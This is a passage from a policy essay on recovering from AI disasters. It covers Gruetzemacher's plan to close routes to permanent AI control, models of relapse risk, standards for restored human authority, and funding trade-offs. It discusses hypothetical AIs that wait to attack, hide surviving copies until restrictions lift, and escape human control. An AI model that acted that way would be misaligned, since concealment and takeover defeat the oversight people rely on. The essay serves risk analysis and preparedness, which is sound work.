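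This argument assumes that the AI loses little by waiting. Gruetzemacher gives the example of an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon, which suggests that even a very capable AI might attack too early and fail. The argument also doesn't cover accidents, such as agents unintentionally breaking a payment network, because those agents aren't waiting for a better moment to attack.

For a "sufficiently capable" AI, the claim is close to true by definition. The real disagreement is about how capable an AI would have to be, and how long AI systems will be dangerous but beatable. If that stage lasts a few months, Yudkowsky and Soares could be right in practice even though recoverable disasters are possible in theory. If it lasts fifteen years, people might have to recover from several disasters.

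### A boundary that preparation can move

Gruetzemacher accepts that some disasters would be impossible to recover from, but he thinks people can change which ones. In his method, experts first list every way an AI could put itself permanently beyond human control, then engineers and regulators close those routes, starting with the easiest. Recovery that was impossible becomes extremely difficult, and further work might make it less so.

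Some of this is engineering, such as robots that stop unless people regularly authorise them to continue. He also suggests the monitoring of equipment that could make engineered pathogens, because many AI takeover scenarios depend on such technology. He says these measures lower the "ceiling" on how bad an incident can get. Food stocks and spare power instead help people survive the harm from their own emergency measures.

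This plan's weak point is the list. If there are 40 routes to permanent control, and people have a 95 per cent chance of closing each one, independently of the others, the chance that they close all 40 is only 13 per cent. Gruetzemacher concedes that the list would always be unfinished and that it is unclear which organisation could manage the work. Many of the measures would also do little unless most countries adopted them.

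An incomplete list could still help a lot, because the aim is to remove the routes that are certain to work. An AI that has to persuade several people, or get past a lock it can't test beforehand, might fail or give itself away. For a society deciding how to prepare, this is the most useful of the three views, since it gives people something to do. It also means any official judgement that a disaster would be recoverable needs a date, because the same disaster could become unrecoverable if a country comes to depend more heavily on an AI or lets its emergency stocks run down.

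### A changing risk of relapse

People could estimate the chance that the AI's harmful activity will return in the coming year, rather than ask whether the disaster is recoverable. They could then revise the estimate as conditions change.

If the annual risk of relapse is a constant h, the chance of going n years without one is (1 − h)ⁿ. At 2 per cent, the chance of going 50 years without a relapse is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. If the risk varies from year to year, the overall chance is the product of each year's chance of avoiding a relapse. The table compares a constant 2 per cent risk with one that halves every ten years and one that starts much lower but doubles every ten years.

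| Annual risk of relapse | No relapse in 10 years | In 20 years | In 50 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% throughout | 82% | 67% | 36% | 0% |
| 2%, halving every decade | 82% | 74% | 68% | 67% |
| 0.5%, doubling every decade | 95% | 86% | 20% | 0% |

The first two cases carry the same risk for the first ten years, so nobody could tell them apart in that period by counting relapses. The third looks best for at least twenty years but turns out worst. In the long run, whether the risk rises or falls matters more than its starting level.

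The risk also has to fall fast enough. Suppose it is 2 per cent a year for ten years, 1 per cent for the next twenty, 0.5 per cent for the forty after that, and so on, halving each time but taking twice as long to do so. The chance of 50 quiet years is then about 60 per cent, not far below the 68 per cent if the risk halves every decade. But the chance of 1,000 quiet years is about 27 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero over longer periods.

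People could reduce the risk by closing software flaws, destroying old equipment and building better defences, but cheaper hardware would increase it. If the memory of cheap television boxes doubled every three years, a model that now needs 250 of them would fit on three after twenty years. The stored weights would be no more capable, but far easier to run. Defenders would have better hardware too, and the old AI might be harmless compared with newer systems, so it isn't clear whether the risk would rise or fall overall.

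### Why quiet years are weak evidence

Even if relapses happened at random, a quiet period would have to be very long to show that the risk was low. If the true risk were 14 per cent a year, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of 20 quiet years. Ruling out a risk of 2 per cent a year by the same standard would take about 148 quiet years.

The problem is worse if the AI may be waiting. Suppose that after containment there is a 50 per cent chance that no copies are left, a 25 per cent chance that surviving copies will restart at random, and a 25 per cent chance that they will restart only when people lift the restrictions. Copies of the random kind have a 10 per cent chance of restarting each year. After 20 years under restrictions with no restart, the chance that copies are waiting has risen from 25 to 32 per cent, because copies of the random kind would probably have restarted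 by then. The chance that no copies are left has risen to 64 per cent, but it can never pass two-thirds, however long people wait. When people do lift the restrictions, the chance of a relapse is about one in three.

A quiet year is evidence only to the extent that the AI would have acted during it. It would therefore make sense to count quiet years from when normal networks reopened, with a separate count for each region.

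Any estimate of relapse risk would depend heavily on guesses like these. The range might be 0.5 to 10 per cent a year, which is wide enough to support almost any policy. Still, it would show people how uncertain the experts are, which the word "recoverable" doesn't. The estimate should also cover how bad a relapse would be, since a return of blackouts would be much worse than a return of junk email.

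The risk of relapse can be zero simply because the disaster never ended, as in Greaves's secret dictatorship. People therefore need a separate standard for judging what they have restored.

### What should count as restored?

Services are the easiest thing to measure. Officials can count working hospitals and hours of electricity, and people who have been without both will care about them most. But the electricity firm from the hypothetical case could meet a standard based on services by turning its agents back on.

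A stricter standard is human authority, meaning that people can have their orders about important systems carried out. The electricity firm would need regular practice days without the AI anyway, and these could also test whether the AI stays disconnected when told to. A government that can't safely keep the AI disconnected has restored the service but not its own control over it.

The most demanding standard is freedom to choose a different future, which is part of Gruetzemacher's test of a good recovery. He also wants a recovery to avoid concentrating power and to leave people with reliable ways of learning what is true. The freedom to choose a different future is close to Ord's idea of potential. Ord gave the Los Angeles Review of Books the example of a disaster that destroys civilisation and also ruins the environment people would need to rebuild it. The survivors might live for thousands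 of years but have few choices.

Freedom is hard to test, and no society has it completely. A country that depended on AI before the disaster may not have been free to give it up even then, so returning to that condition would be a poor goal. One practical test is whether people could reverse the main decisions they made during the emergency. They couldn't if parliament had no way to cancel the leader's emergency powers, or if the only working payment system belonged to one AI company.

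These standards are useful at different times. Restored services could be enough to justify ending emergency aid. Human authority seems the right minimum for calling a country recovered, because without it people can't respond to a relapse. Freedom to choose might take decades to judge, but it is the best guide to whether the recovery was good. A government could report all three separately, along with the estimated relapse risk and the date of the next review.

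### Prevention, recovery and disasters short of extinction

The share of disasters that people could recover from makes a large difference to where money does the most good. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI disaster over some period. A recoverable one would cost $10 trillion. An unrecoverable one counts as $200 trillion, although no sum really fits. Governments can choose among three programmes:

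- Prevention cuts the chance of a disaster from 10 to 9 per cent.
- Recovery planning cuts the cost of a recoverable disaster by 30 per cent.
- Moving the boundary makes two in every hundred disasters recoverable that otherwise would not have been.

The table shows the expected saving from each.

| Share of disasters that are unrecoverable | Prevention | Recovery planning | Moving the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
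| 10% | $290 billion | $270 billion | $380 billion |
| 90% | $1,810 billion | $30 billion | $380 billion |

The three programmes are worth similar amounts if most disasters are recoverable, but prevention is worth about 60 times as much as recovery planning if most are not. Moving the boundary has the same value in both rows, which makes it attractive when people can't agree on what share of disasters is recoverable. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably doubt that moving the boundary works at all against the most capable AI. The figures don't include what each programme costs.

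Relapse risk affects the choice between temporary and permanent measures. Suppose the risk is 2 per cent a year and a relapse would end the recovery for good. People would then have an average of 49 more years without a relapse. Halving the risk for this year alone raises that average to 49.5 years, while halving it permanently raises it to 99. Patching the flaws that let the AI in is therefore worth far more than an extra year of intensive searching, unless the search finds the last copies of the AI.

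The result changes if the risk is already falling. If it halves every decade, halving this year's risk adds nearly seven quiet years over the next thousand, because a society that survives the dangerous early period can expect to last. The philosopher David Thorstad has examined the same issue for existential risk in general. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the case for enormous benefits from reducing existential risk depends on a "time of perils", a fairly short period of high risk followed by very low risk. He considers three arguments for expecting one and finds them unconvincing. After an AI disaster, people would need evidence that the risk was falling before they gave the early years special priority.

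A disaster that people could survive might get too little attention because Bostrom's threshold puts it in the less important category. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls that threshold callous and too high to be useful, because it treats past violence against particular peoples as endurable on the grounds that humanity could eventually recover. The criticism has some force, since "humanity" can recover from a disaster while most of the people in one country do not. Bostrom's essay described even the worst wars and epidemics as "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Still, people can put permanent losses in a separate category without neglecting other losses.

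The priority that the lesser disasters deserve depends partly on ethics. Among people alive today, a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that kills 800 million has the same expected death toll, 40 million, as a 0.5 per cent chance that all 8 billion die. If future generations count fully, the extinction risk matters far more. Greaves notes that philosophers disagree about how bad early extinction would be, and that some approaches to population ethics give no clear answer.

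People who care mainly about the distant future also have a reason to prepare for recoverable disasters. Gruetzemacher argues that a faster and better recovery lowers existential risk, because a damaged society is more likely to collapse or accept a bad form of government. If a recoverable disaster has a 10 per cent chance, and one in twenty such disasters would lead to a permanent loss, it adds as much existential risk as a direct threat with a probability of 0.5 per cent. A separate budget for these disasters would be sensible for both reasons, because if they had to compete with extinction risks for funding, people could always make the small chance of extinction look more important.
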